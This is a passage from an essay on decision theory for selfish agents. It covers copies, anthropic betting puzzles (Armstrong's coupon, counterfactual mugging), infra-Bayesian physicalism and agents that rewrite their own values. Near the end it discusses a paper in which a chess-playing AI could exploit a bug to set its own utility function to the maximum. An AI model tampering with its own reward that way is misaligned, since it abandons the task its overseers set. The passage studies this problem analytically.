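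Picking one person from a numbered list of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, but a microphysical description doesn't include a list of people. Given a coordinate system, it takes about 268 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe, and about 59 more to pick out one second since the Big Bang. The program would then need a rule for reading an experience off the matter in that cubic metre, and nobody knows how long that rule would be.

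UDASSA does give a general method for assigning probabilities to who you are, which a selfish agent needs. Lingens, lost in one of two libraries, had to assign a probability to being each man. On the grid, picking out a column takes about 7 bits whether it is column 10 or column 60, so A and B would get roughly equal weight. An agent that could not tell which pattern it was would put the probability of being A at about one half.

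However, this method would give a person whose location took 10 fewer bits to state about a thousand times the weight, although being easy to find seems irrelevant to whether one is that person. The lengths also depend on which universal computer one uses. And a selfish agent that plans ahead needs to know which later experiences will be its own, but UDASSA only gives each experience a weight. The wiki entry *UDASSA* reports that Dai was the first to propose the theory and later gave it up in favour of UDT.

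Even if someone fixed all of these problems, UDASSA would supply only the probabilities in the sum over centred worlds, which an altruist could use too. The location the agent had specified could affect what it wanted only if its utility function took *i* as an argument.

### Drawing the boundary inside the model

Another approach is to keep AIXI's division between agent and environment but make it part of the agent's world model. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* does this with states of the environment, observations, internal states of the agent, and actions. Four functions connect them. The environment determines what the agent observes, the observation determines the agent's internal state, the internal state determines the action, and the action changes the environment.

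A utility function can then depend on any of the four. A paperclip maximiser values states of the environment, an agent that cares only about being happy values its own internal states, and one that wants to live in a perfect virtual reality values observations. Some people value both their own happiness and the state of the world, so their utility functions depend on more than one of the four. A selfish agent can value "my internal states" without any description of itself, because the model has only one set of internal states. The boundary identifies the agent, as the line "self = A" did in the robot's memory.

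The drawback is that the model must start with the boundary between agent and environment in the right place. In one example, the environment is "all ways the universe could be", the observations are the possible images on a monitor, and the actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. But a complete state of the universe includes the computer that runs the agent, so the agent's internal states appear twice, once on its own side of the boundary and once as electrons somewhere in the environment. Finding the second set requires a bridge rule.

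The boundary also leaves out some of the greatest threats to a selfish agent. In this model, the environment can change the agent's internal state only by changing what it observes. A blow to the head or an anaesthetic would therefore have to count as an observation. A designer could add "dead" as an internal state, along with an observation that leads to it, but then the designer, not the physics, would determine what kills the agent.

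### Valuing computations instead of matter

Kosoy and Appel reject any design in which each hypothesis comes with its own translation from physics to the things the agent values, because they regard such a translation as another bridge rule with the same faults. For example, an agent with these translations might take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics doubles if every paperclip is red, because redness is simple in the terms it uses for its values.

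They propose instead that the agent value computations. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts depend on the program's output. For example, if a machine calculates the thousandth digit of pi and shows it on a screen, the display would be different if the digit were different. A rock drifting through space doesn't run that program, because the rock would be the same whatever the digit was.

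This test makes sense only if the agent leaves open what the program outputs, so these agents have a kind of uncertainty that doesn't reduce to definite probabilities. The name "infra-Bayesian" refers to a theory of such uncertainty. According to Kosoy, with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform would more or less imply that the world always runs every program.

The agent finds itself by working out which inputs the world runs the agent's source code on. A selfish agent cares about which histories of actions and observations its code goes through. Its goal therefore still applies when the model of physics changes. A classical model and a quantum model can both describe a world that runs the code, and the agent doesn't have to identify its atoms in either.

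This is the most thorough of the repairs, but it assumes that the agent has access to its own source code. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this and note that an earlier decision theory made the same assumption. For humans, the assumption brings back Dai's complaint about built-in descriptions, since a newborn has access to neither the program of her brain nor a description of her face.

The proposal doesn't break the tie on the grid either. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that if an agent cares about seeing a red room, it only matters that the agent sees the room, not where it is at the time. If A and B run the same program on the same inputs, the program has run on those inputs whichever of them survives. The agent in A would therefore have no reason to prefer A's survival until A and B received different inputs.

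The framework also has a consequence that many people would find hard to accept. Its monotonicity principle requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Let *L* be its loss, which is lower in better outcomes. The principle requires

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

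The agent could assign a loss of 10 to seeing neither room, 6 to seeing only red, 4 to seeing only green and 1 to seeing both. But it could not then assign 12 to seeing only red, however horrible the red room was, because death is always the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent of this kind.

A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the framework could describe them. Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know," and listed several possibilities. Another reader suggested that preferring death to such outcomes is a side effect of evolution. Our ancestors had to avoid certain disasters almost no matter what, so evolution gave them an aversion to intense suffering that can become stronger than the wish to live. That may be how the preference arose, but it doesn't show that people are mistaken to have it. A theory of selfishness should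 be able to describe someone who would rather die than suffer terribly.

In a review about a year after the post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and said that every solution she knew of required biting "a strange philosophical bullet". She still considered the framework her best guess about naturalised induction. That judgement is hard to assess because she and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn faster than ordinary ones, and several readers wrote that the mathematics had put them off.

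### Is the boundary in the world or in the map?

One could reply that physics was never going to contain a boundary around an agent, because boundaries belong to maps. Even the grid argument used the names A and B, although the grid has only cells. Anyone who asks which particles belong to an agent, or to a chair, has already begun to group particles into things. On this view, nothing is missing from the microphysical description, and it is a mistake to search it for a self.

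A glass of water contains about eight trillion trillion molecules, and no agent could track them all to predict whether the glass will fall off the table. An agent needs a coarser model that contains glasses and tables. Even an agent that believed only particles exist would therefore do most of its planning with objects, and one of those objects could be the distinguished one. Dai's AI would not need a description of itself in terms of particles if its utility function used the coarser model, as a human's seems to.

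This is mostly right, but the agent still has to connect the two models. If someone offers to replace half of its circuits, it has to work out what that physical change means for the object it treats as itself. A utility function defined on the coarser model is only as definite as that model, and Dai describes people's everyday models as a hodgepodge that evolution put together.

Some boundaries may also depend less on the observer than the reply suggests. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) distinguish an observer's summaries of a system from those the system itself produces. A cell's signalling network does not distinguish all the molecules that could occur in it, and its own rules of interaction determine which differences have any effect. When the temperature rises, the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration before oxygen falls, and it does so whether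 or not a biologist describes it.

Horibe and Suzuki accept that observers still have to discover these summaries. If their distinction is correct, an agent with a microphysical model could look for matter that summarises and regulates its own behaviour, and find candidates for itself that nobody had marked on a map. On the grid, however, A and B would both be candidates, and the agent would still need a connection to one of them.

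## What does a selfish agent want when there are copies of it?

When two identical patterns share a grid, each can favour itself if it has a pointer to itself. But an agent may have to choose without knowing how many copies of it there are. It then needs to assign a value to worlds where only a copy of it exists. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong described a betting problem of this kind and concluded that calling an agent selfish does not determine how it should bet.

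A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate rooms. It offers to sell each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. None of them knows how the coin fell or whether anyone else exists. Since the people are identical, they all make the same choice. Armstrong assumes that utility is proportional to money. What is the most that a selfish person should pay for the coupon?

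This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which philosophers disagree about how probable tails is for someone in this position. Some say one half, because the coin is fair, and would pay up to 50p. Others say two thirds, because tails produces twice as many people, and would pay up to about 67p. Armstrong avoids the dispute by using the coin's ordinary probability of one half throughout and deriving both prices from differences in what people value.

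### Two prices for one coupon

The two people are called Jack and Roger. On tails they both exist, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Jack does not care what happens in worlds where he doesn't exist, the table shows what buying at a price of £*x* is worth to him.

| Outcome | Probability | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −*x* |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 |
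| Tails, Jack is in room 1 | 1/4 | 1 − *x* |
| Tails, Jack is in room 2 | 1/4 | 1 − *x* |

His expected utility from buying is

$$0.25(-x) + 0.25(0) + 0.5(1-x) = 0.5 - 0.75x$$

This is positive when *x* is below 2/3, so he pays up to about 67p.

But "Jack" and "Roger" are only labels, since the two people are exactly alike. Jack might see no real difference between a heads world that contains him and a heads world that contains a perfect copy of him instead. Armstrong asks whether we would treat a friend differently on hearing that she was a perfect copy and the original had never existed. If Jack counts whoever exists on heads as himself, the 0 in the table becomes −*x*, and his expected utility is

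$$0.5(-x) + 0.5(1-x) = 0.5 - x$$

If Jack counts Roger as himself, he pays at most 50p. At a price of 60p he expects to lose 10p by buying, whereas he would expect to gain 5p if he ignored Roger's world.

Armstrong later called the Jack who pays 67p physically selfish and the Jack who pays 50p psychologically selfish. The two Jacks agree about the coin and about how much money each person will have, and differ only in how much they care that Roger loses money in a world without Jack.

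### Armstrong's earlier answer

Three years before, Armstrong had accepted only the lower price. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, compared selfish people with average utilitarians, who want the average welfare of everyone in the world to be as high as possible. If everyone buys the coupon, the average gain is −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails, so an average utilitarian pays up to 50p. (A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, counts the gain on tails twice and pays up to 67p.)

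A selfish buyer also gets −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails. Armstrong proposed an axiom that agents should choose alike if their situations have the same set-up, the same possible choices and the same utilities. By this axiom, selfish buyers should also pay up to 50p.

A commenter, Manfred, proposed a counterexample to the axiom that adds a second coin toss. The machine creates nobody if the coins fall heads then tails, and one person otherwise. Every buyer still gets −*x* if the first coin fell heads and 1 − *x* if it fell tails, but an average utilitarian would now pay 67p. Armstrong replied that average utilitarians care about who shares a world with whom, and he blocked the counterexample by tightening the axiom to require the same number of people in each world. However, the average utilitarian's calculation in Manfred's case is the same as the physically selfish Jack's, except that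 an empty world replaces the one containing only Roger. The axiom gives Jack no reason to treat Roger's world differently from an empty one.

Dai asked what happens when a selfish person learns which room she is in. Suppose the machine always uses room 1 on heads, and the person in room 1 can buy a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Armstrong calculated that a selfish person who didn't know her room would want to commit to paying up to 67p if she turned out to be in room 1, because on tails she would have only an even chance of being the one who lost the money. Once she knew she was in room 1, she would pay only up to 50p. Armstrong acknowledged that telling her the room changes her utility function as well as her information, because she stops averaging over both rooms.

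Dai's other example involves no copying. Someone takes a hundred people off the street and tosses a coin, then tells 99 of them how it fell and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you hear "heads", how much should you pay for a ticket that pays £1 on heads? The natural answer is up to 99p. But suppose the ticket costs £*x* and you average over everyone who might be you, which here means everyone who heard "heads". If the coin fell heads, 99 people each gain £(1 − *x*), so the average is also £(1 − *x*). If it fell tails, one person loses £*x*. The rule treats these averages as equally likely, so you would pay only up to 50p.

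Armstrong answered that averaging over all hundred people gives 99p. Dai pointed out that Armstrong had used a different rule to get his answer for selfish people. Armstrong then suggested that anyone who averaged only over those who heard "heads" would also have to account for that message being much more common when the coin fell heads. That would give the right answer here, but it would also undermine the argument for 50p in the coupon case, where being created is more common on tails. Dai added that in an infinite universe every observation happens to somebody somewhere, so an agent that followed the 2011 rule would never change its bets in response to evidence. This seems to me a decisive objection to the rule, though not to every selfish agent that pays 50p.

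### The gnome in the empty room

The LessWrong user Beluga argued for 67p in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, imagining that each room already contains a gnome before the coin toss. If a person appears in its room, the gnome adopts that person's goals and gives advice. Because the gnome existed before the toss, it can treat the person's appearance as ordinary evidence. A person is certain to appear in its room on tails, but has a one-half chance of appearing there on heads. A gnome that sees a person should therefore think tails twice as likely as heads, and advise a selfish person to pay up to 67p.

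Another user, lackofcheese, worked out the argument in more detail, and Armstrong noticed that it no longer needed the gnomes. This led to the derivation with Jack's four outcomes.

The gnomes still help us find the source of the disagreement, which is the gnome in the empty room. Beluga's gnome does not care what happens if nobody appears in its room. Armstrong suggested a gnome that adopts the goals of the nearest person, wherever that person is. On heads, this gnome loses *x* even if its own room is empty, so it advises paying only up to 50p. lackofcheese objected that this gnome cares about a world that the selfish person in its room doesn't care about. But only a physically selfish person doesn't care about that world, so we can't use the gnomes to decide which kind of selfishness is correct.

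Beluga also gave an argument against the higher price. A selfish person might pay Omega in counterfactual mugging because the person who pays and the person who would have been rewarded have the same past self. The people created by the machine have no shared past, so someone who might have been in Jack's room if the coin had fallen differently is no more Jack than the person next door is. Beluga's imagined egoist therefore bets like an average utilitarian. The step from "none of these people is me" to averaging is not obvious. Beluga wondered whether everyday selfishness had no unique meaning in such cases.

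### Selfishness as a partial description

Armstrong reached the same conclusion. He describes ordinary selfishness as valuing the happiness of one's future selves, expecting them to form a single line through time and change only slowly. This description gives a utility only to worlds where nobody copies the agent. Many complete utility functions assign the same values to those worlds but different values to the rest, and the physically selfish Jack and the psychologically selfish Jack have two such functions. Armstrong compares "selfish agent" to "featherless biped", a partial definition that people mistake for a complete one.

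He therefore thinks it is pointless to argue about which Jack is really selfish. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds might disagree about the first penguin they see, and there could still be a best answer. The commenter is right that it proves little if people agree on ordinary cases but disagree on strange ones. With penguins, though, we can look for facts about anatomy and ancestry that explain why the familiar birds belong together. Jack and Roger already know all the relevant facts about the machine, so it's unclear what further discovery would settle their price.

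Philosophers have many theories of what makes a future person the same person as you. Armstrong turns each theory into a utility function by having the agent value another being's welfare only if, under that theory, the being is the agent. Suppose a machine scans a man and builds copies of him elsewhere. The table shows whom he would value, before the scan, under four such functions.

| Theory | Original destroyed, one copy | Original destroyed, two copies | Original survives, one copy |
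|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological: you are whoever inherits your memories and character | the copy | both copies | the original and the copy |
| Bodily: you are whoever has your body | nobody | nobody | the original |
| Non-branching: you continue only if you have one successor | the copy | nobody | nobody |
| Closest continuer: you are whoever is most like you | the copy | a tie | the original |

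The closest-continuer idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. lackofcheese asked what an agent should do about ties, and Armstrong answered that people could break them using their other values. If one duplicate of a man joined a religion that the man thought silly and the other did things he approved of, he might regard the second as his true self. A utility function can include such a rule, but the rule doesn't follow from the word "selfish".

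An agent can also give its copies partial weight. Suppose Jack gives Roger's loss a weight *s* between 0 and 1, depending on how similar they are. The most Jack will pay is 2/(3 + *s*) pounds, which is 67p when *s* = 0, about 57p when *s* = 0.5, and 50p when *s* = 1.

The translation also removes an old puzzle about memory. A student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers being a lawyer but nothing about her youth. If memory made people identical, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student. There is no contradiction, however, in the student caring about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer. Armstrong calls this pattern inelegant but not ridiculous.

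Some of these utility functions hardly seem selfish. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) considers the view that he is no more connected to the person who will have his name in five seconds than he is to Britney Spears. He doubts that, if he were really selfish, he could jump off a cliff without worrying because he believed a different person would hit the ground. Armstrong allows that an agent could value none of its future selves, in which case it would soon die, but this would not be a problem by its own values.

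### When Jack learns his name

lackofcheese had an objection to some selfish agents that pay only 50p. Such an agent knows that it is either Jack or Roger. If it learns that it is Jack, it will pay up to 67p, and if it learns that it is Roger, it will also pay up to 67p. Why, then, does it refuse to pay more than 50p now? In an earlier form of the objection, the agent learns which of two rooms it is in, although the rooms have no effect on the payoff.

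The agent that lackofcheese had in mind averages, within each world, the gains of everyone it might be. Before it learns its name, every world contains one or two people it might be, so it values buying at 0.5 − *x*. Once it knows it is Jack, the heads world with only Roger contains nobody it might be, so it drops that world and values buying at 0.5 − 0.75*x*.

A trader could exploit this. Before the agent knows its name, it will sell a coupon for 55p, since it values one at 50p. After learning its name, it will buy the coupon back for 60p, since it now values one at 67p. It loses 5p whichever name it learns and however the coin lands.

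Armstrong first replied that the problem disappears if the agent recognises that its decision is linked to the other person's. lackofcheese answered that linked decisions can justify a loss when another possible self gains from it, as in counterfactual mugging. But in this case, lackofcheese said, Roger would want to pay the higher price too. Armstrong then questioned the utility function. It averages over people, as a psychologically selfish agent would, but leaves out worlds without the agent, as a physically selfish one would. He doubted that anyone could write this mixture as a coherent utility function over worlds. lackofcheese had already said that the objection was to this kind of function, not to everyone who pays 50p.

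The psychologically selfish Jack described earlier has a coherent function, because he keeps counting Roger as himself after learning his own name. But he still has to apply Armstrong's point about linked decisions. The table shows his expected gain in pence, judged before the coin toss, when the price is 60p and each person has learnt his name.

| | Roger buys if he exists | Roger refuses |
|---|---|---|
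| Jack buys if he exists | −10 | 5 |
| Jack refuses | −15 | 0 |

Jack gets 5p more by buying, whatever Roger does. If Jack treats Roger's choice as fixed, he will buy. Roger will buy for the same reason, so Jack's expected gain is −10p. If Jack treats the two choices as linked, he compares −10p with 0 and refuses. His limit then stays at 50p whether or not he knows his name, and the trader can't exploit him.

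So Armstrong's replies work for an agent that uses UDT, because it still gives weight to the world with only Roger after learning that it is Jack. They do not help a psychologically selfish agent that updates in the ordinary way. When that agent learns that it is Jack, it drops the world with only Roger, raises its limit to 67p and loses money to the trader. Whether someone accepts the replies will depend largely on whether they accept that an agent should keep giving weight to possibilities it has ruled out. lackofcheese accepted this but still disagreed with nearly every argument for paying 50p.

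### Adding, averaging and not existing

An agent that doesn't know its name also has to decide what to do about the tails world, where two people might be itself. It can add their gains or average them, and lackofcheese thought that either could count as selfish. Averaging leads to 50p. Adding gives

$$0.5(-x) + 0.5 \times 2(1-x) = 1 - 1.5x$$

so the agent pays up to 67p. An agent that adds is not simply being generous to its copies. When it finds out which one it is, it stops caring about the other, whereas an altruist would continue to care.

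Armstrong thought adding could also lead to trouble. Suppose that on tails, either person can put on a film that both will enjoy. Before learning its name, the agent would count the enjoyment twice, but afterwards only once. lackofcheese was not persuaded, because if the two people's decisions are linked, each also gets to watch the film that the other puts on.

Armstrong also gave an example that favours averaging. You are a computer program that will eat a chocolate bar and later stub its toe. Several computers run identical copies of you in sync, and the number of computers can change from moment to moment without you noticing. If you add up the copies' welfare, you should pay for more computers during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe. If you average it, the number of computers makes no difference to you.

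Averaging also has odd consequences. In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai asks whether someone who expects to be tortured in an hour should spend the hour making copies of himself who won't be tortured. If the torture has a utility of −100, making 99 comfortable copies, each with a utility of 0, would raise the average from −100 to −1. The total would still be −100, and the person being tortured would suffer just as much.

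Yudkowsky describes a similar trick that works if extra copies add experience. You buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and arrange for a computer to run a trillion copies of you for ten seconds if the ticket wins. The expected number of copies who see a win is a thousand, compared with about one who sees a loss. If you should expect to have the experience that most of your copies have, you should expect to see yourself win. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept this, but he did not think that denying that extra copies add experience would avoid the problem.

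A physically selfish agent must also assign a value to worlds where it does not exist. Armstrong calls this value *C* and sets it to zero. In the coupon case, the value of *C* doesn't affect Jack's decision, because his expected utility includes the term 0.25*C* whether he buys or not. The value matters when a decision affects whether the agent exists.

Suppose a machine predicts Jack's choices perfectly and will create him only if he would give up 10 units of happiness from a life worth 50. If Jack values non-existence at 0, a policy of giving up the units is worth 40 to him and refusing is worth 0, so he gives them up. If he values non-existence at 45, he refuses. A Jack who updated on his own existence would also refuse, since he would already have his life and would rather keep all 50 units, so the machine would never create him.

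*SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified version of UDT, led to a discussion of the same number, *C*. One reader suggested that an agent might care about outcomes only in worlds where it existed, and so refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The post's author agreed that replacing the utility of all other worlds with a constant could reproduce the effect of updating. But when a decision determines whether the agent exists, the constant influences the choice, and nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to it. The author found this odd for a number introduced only to imitate updating. This is a good reason not to treat *C* as a technical detail, but a person who preferred existing to not existing would have some such number anyway.

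### What a pointer to oneself can settle

Each person the machine creates starts with a distinguished object, the body in the room with the coupon. In reply to lackofcheese, Armstrong suggested that the simplest way to extend ordinary selfishness is to have the utility function favour whatever physical being it resides in. The agent can then have preferences before it learns its name or room. This is the pointer that Nesov proposed, and it makes each copy favour itself once the copies exist. Dai notes in the comments on *SUDT* that a UDT agent lacks this feature. If someone copies a UDT agent, both copies give the first copy the same weight relative to the second, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself.

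In the coupon case, the pointer determines the value of the tails world. The person who has the pointer gains 1 − *x*, and the neighbour's gain doesn't count. But the pointer can't determine the value of the heads world that contains only Roger, because Jack's pointer doesn't exist there, and Roger's points to Roger. The two prices depended on whether Jack should count Roger's loss as his own.

Jack could refuse to consider worlds without him and use Lewis's sum over centred worlds. Someone who knows that he exists but not his name has three to consider: being the only person on heads, being in room 1 on tails, and being in room 2 on tails. Jack pays up to 50p if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and up to 67p if each is 1/3. The pointer doesn't supply these probabilities. A theory such as UDASSA would, but its weights have their own problems.

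The charging robot also faces a difficult choice before a copy exists. Suppose an engineer offers to copy its program into a second body. If it refuses, it will end the day with a charge of 6. If it agrees, its current body will end the day with a charge of 8 and the new one with a charge of 2. Once there are two robots, the line "self = A" will make each look after the body it controls. But when deciding whether to be copied, the robot has to compare a future with one successor to a future with two.

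| What the robot values | Refuses | Agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of its original body | 6 | 8 |
| Total charge of its successors | 6 | 10 |
| Average charge of its successors | 6 | 5 |
| Charge of its only successor, or 0 if it has two | 6 | 0 |

The robot agrees to the copying under the first two rules and refuses under the last two. The line "self = A" fits all four, because whoever wrote it assumed the robot would have one successor. If nobody has ever offered to copy the robot, we can't tell from its past behaviour which rule it follows either.

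## Would a selfish agent keep its selfishness if it could rewrite itself?

A selfish agent that is about to have two successors may want them to be less selfish than they will be. In a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai described an egoist about to go through a copying machine. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

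Before the copying, the egoist thinks he is equally likely to end up as either copy. If the chooser keeps the pleasure, the egoist expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 units. If the chooser gives it away, he expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. He therefore wants the chooser to give it away. But the chooser will never feel the other copy's pleasure, so it compares 1 unit with nothing and keeps the pleasure. The egoist can foresee this, so he would like to turn himself into a different kind of agent before he enters the machine.

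Egoists who count their successors differently mostly face the same problem. One who adds up his successors' pleasure also wants the gift, because the total is 2 with it and 1 without it. One who cares only about his original body wants the gift only if the new body makes the choice, but then the new body will refuse. An egoist who thinks he would survive as neither copy has no selfish reason to prefer either option.

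Now suppose both copies get the choice. The table shows how much pleasure one copy receives.

| | The other copy gives | The other copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| This copy gives | 2 | 0 |
| This copy keeps | 3 | 1 |

Each copy gets 1 unit more by keeping, whatever the other does, so both keep and get 1 unit each. If both had given, each would have gotten 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the egoist would have wanted both copies to give.

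In the dilemma, the copies might manage this without rewriting themselves. They run the same program in the same situation, so they will make the same decision. A copy that takes this into account compares 2 with 1 and gives, for purely selfish reasons. In Dai's original case, the chooser can't reason this way because the other copy has nothing to decide. The chooser will give only if it cares about the other copy or follows the policy that was best before the copying.

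### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a similar conflict without a copying machine. Omega tosses a coin. On heads it asks for $100, and on tails it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on heads. (Nesov's original has heads and tails the other way round.) Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs the agent $100.

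Someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if he failed to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the deal only after the toss. He also specifies that Omega will never return, and that the coin is deterministic, so there are hardly any parallel worlds in which it landed the other way. The person who pays therefore can't justify it as a way to build his reputation or help a real counterpart elsewhere.

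Dai's perception-determined agent and his agent with changing values both refuse to pay the $100 after heads, because by then neither gives any weight to the $10,000. Before the toss, both would value paying at $4,950. If they knew about the deal at that point and could rewrite themselves, they would become agents that pay. An agent that hears about the deal only after heads has no reason to do this. At most, it would keep its $100 and rewrite itself to pay in future games.

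Even beforehand, whether the agent should rewrite itself depends on which predictors it expects to meet. A commenter invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, it can expect to gain $4,950 × (1 − *p*) if it is disposed to pay Omega and $10,000 × *p* if it is disposed to refuse. Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. An agent that expected only Omega would still want to change, so this doesn't undermine Dai's point.

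### What a builder has to write down

An agent can also build a successor to pursue its goals. Suppose robot N's program is "maximise the charge of the object marked as self", and N builds a helper to keep it charged. If N copies this program into the helper, the helper will mark its own body as self and compete with N for the charger. Yudkowsky's paperclip agent did not have this problem, because a helper with a copy of its goal would also try to make paperclips.

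To get the help it wants, N has to give the helper a different goal, "maximise the charge of robot N", along with some way to identify N. The pointer in N's own program worked because it stayed in N. In another machine, N needs a description. (N can still edit its own program without this problem, as long as the program goes on running in the same body.)

N could identify itself to the helper by its serial number or as "the robot that built me", which the helper could follow without knowing anything else about N. But if the helper later builds another helper and copies the phrase "the robot that built me", the new machine will look after the first helper and neglect N. The phrase would have to become "the robot that built the robot that built me", with another link in each generation. N could instead connect its own battery gauge to the helper by radio. The helper would then serve whichever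 robot carried the transmitter, even if someone moved the transmitter to a different robot.

Dai objected that newborns have no built-in description of themselves. Nesov pointed out in the comments that an agent able to observe itself can acquire a description. On his view, a definition of oneself is a structure with a known relation to the thing it defines. A person's past brain state could serve as this definition, and the person can learn about it from memory and from accounts of their behaviour, in principle to any level of detail. An adult who wanted a machine to look after them could give it photographs, medical records and a brain scan.

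I think this is a good answer for adults, and it explains how someone could begin life with only a pointer and later turn himself into an agent with a fixed description. But he would have to settle questions the pointer left open. A scan from Monday describes a copy made on Monday as well as it describes him, so he would have to decide whether the machine should look after the copy too. If he doesn't specify this, whether it does will depend on how it happens to interpret the scan.

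### Freezing selfish values

Dai's agent with changing values starts out caring about everyone, and stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations it has. Suppose there are eight people, and three yes-or-no observations can tell them apart. One of them, Ann, can either keep 10 units of food or arrange for all eight to get 3 units each. If Ann is this kind of agent, she values the two options as follows.

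| Observations Ann has made | People she cares about | Keeping | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 24 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

After one observation, Ann wants to share the food, but she can foresee that after another she will want to keep it. By her present values, keeping it would be a loss of 2 units. Dai says an AI of this kind would replace its changing values with a static copy of its present ones. Ann would share if she froze her values after one observation and keep the food if she froze them after three, so how selfish she ended up would depend on when she got the chance to rewrite herself.

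Ann's frozen values would favour her over the other seven people but treat all her later versions alike. If she freezes her values after three observations and then goes through the copying machine, both copies will have made those observations, so each will care equally about both, and the chooser will give away the 2 units. If she freezes them before Omega's toss, she will pay on heads, because she still cares about the version of her that sees tails.

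*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its goal. In the paper's example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function. With one command, it could make every situation worth 1, the highest possible score.

If the AI judges each future by the utility function it will have then, no option is better than sending that command. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic. If it judges futures by its present function but overlooks how rewriting would affect its later choices, it is indifferent to rewriting and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent, in their terms, judges futures by its present function and also foresees how it would behave after a change. It leaves the chess goal alone because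 a later self that was content with any position would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only changes that leave its later choices equally good by its original utility function.

They add that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to become one that doesn't learn. Ann has the same reason to keep her values fixed.

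Their theorem doesn't contradict Dai, because it doesn't apply to either of the cases that trouble him. It covers agents whose utility depends on their own inputs, the kind that Dai says would rewrite themselves. But Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's inputs depend only on its outward actions and never directly on how it has rewritten itself. Omega violates this assumption by rewarding an agent for what it would have done. The theorem's model also contains a single history of actions and inputs, so it can't represent an agent with two successors.

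### Rewinding them instead

Dai doubts that people judge their own values as such an AI would. He says we instead use something mysterious that we call "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo it. Ann could go back to the values she had after two observations, or one, or none. If she returned to the values she had before any observations, she would care equally about all eight people and no longer be selfish.

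Dai also mentions that people might keep a decision theory that seems irrational, because they value having one that isn't too alien. He does not choose between these options.

Ann's present values give her no reason to rewind. After three observations, she values keeping the food at 10 and sharing it at 3, so by those values she would lose 7 units if she rewrote herself to share. Freezing serves the values an agent has now, but rewinding makes sense only if something other than those values can overrule them. An AI or a person would need a reason to accept that authority.

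Also, rewinding leads to altruism only because Dai's design starts with altruism. Nobody has shown that newborns care about everyone and then narrow their concern. If Ann has had a distinguished object all along, her earliest values were already selfish, and she has only learned from her observations which person she is.

Ann might still share the food. If she ignored everything she had observed, she would have one chance in eight of being the person with the food. Keeping it would be worth 10/8 = 1.25 units to her and sharing would be worth 3, so she would want to share for selfish reasons. But she would have to set aside her knowledge that she is Ann, and a selfish person would need a reason to do that.

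An agent following UDT can still use some of what it has learned. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the payment depends on what the agent would do across all the practice tosses it might have seen, it should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

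So an agent has reason to set evidence aside when someone's treatment of it depends on what it would have done without that evidence. Omega treats the agent this way, but in the food example nobody rewards Ann for what she would have done if she had turned out to be Ben. That weakens any practical case for her to decide as she would have before her first observation.

### When an updateless agent trusts itself

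By 2023, Dai had turned his complaint about particular designs into a general claim that indexical values, which are preferences over centred worlds, are not reflectively consistent. He added that UDT only appears to solve the problem. Its utility function takes a whole world as input, with no individual marked, so UDT excludes indexical values by assumption, even though people seem to have them.

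Proofs that UDT agents have no motive to rewrite themselves rely on the same feature. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They begin with the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, and assume that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Then for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

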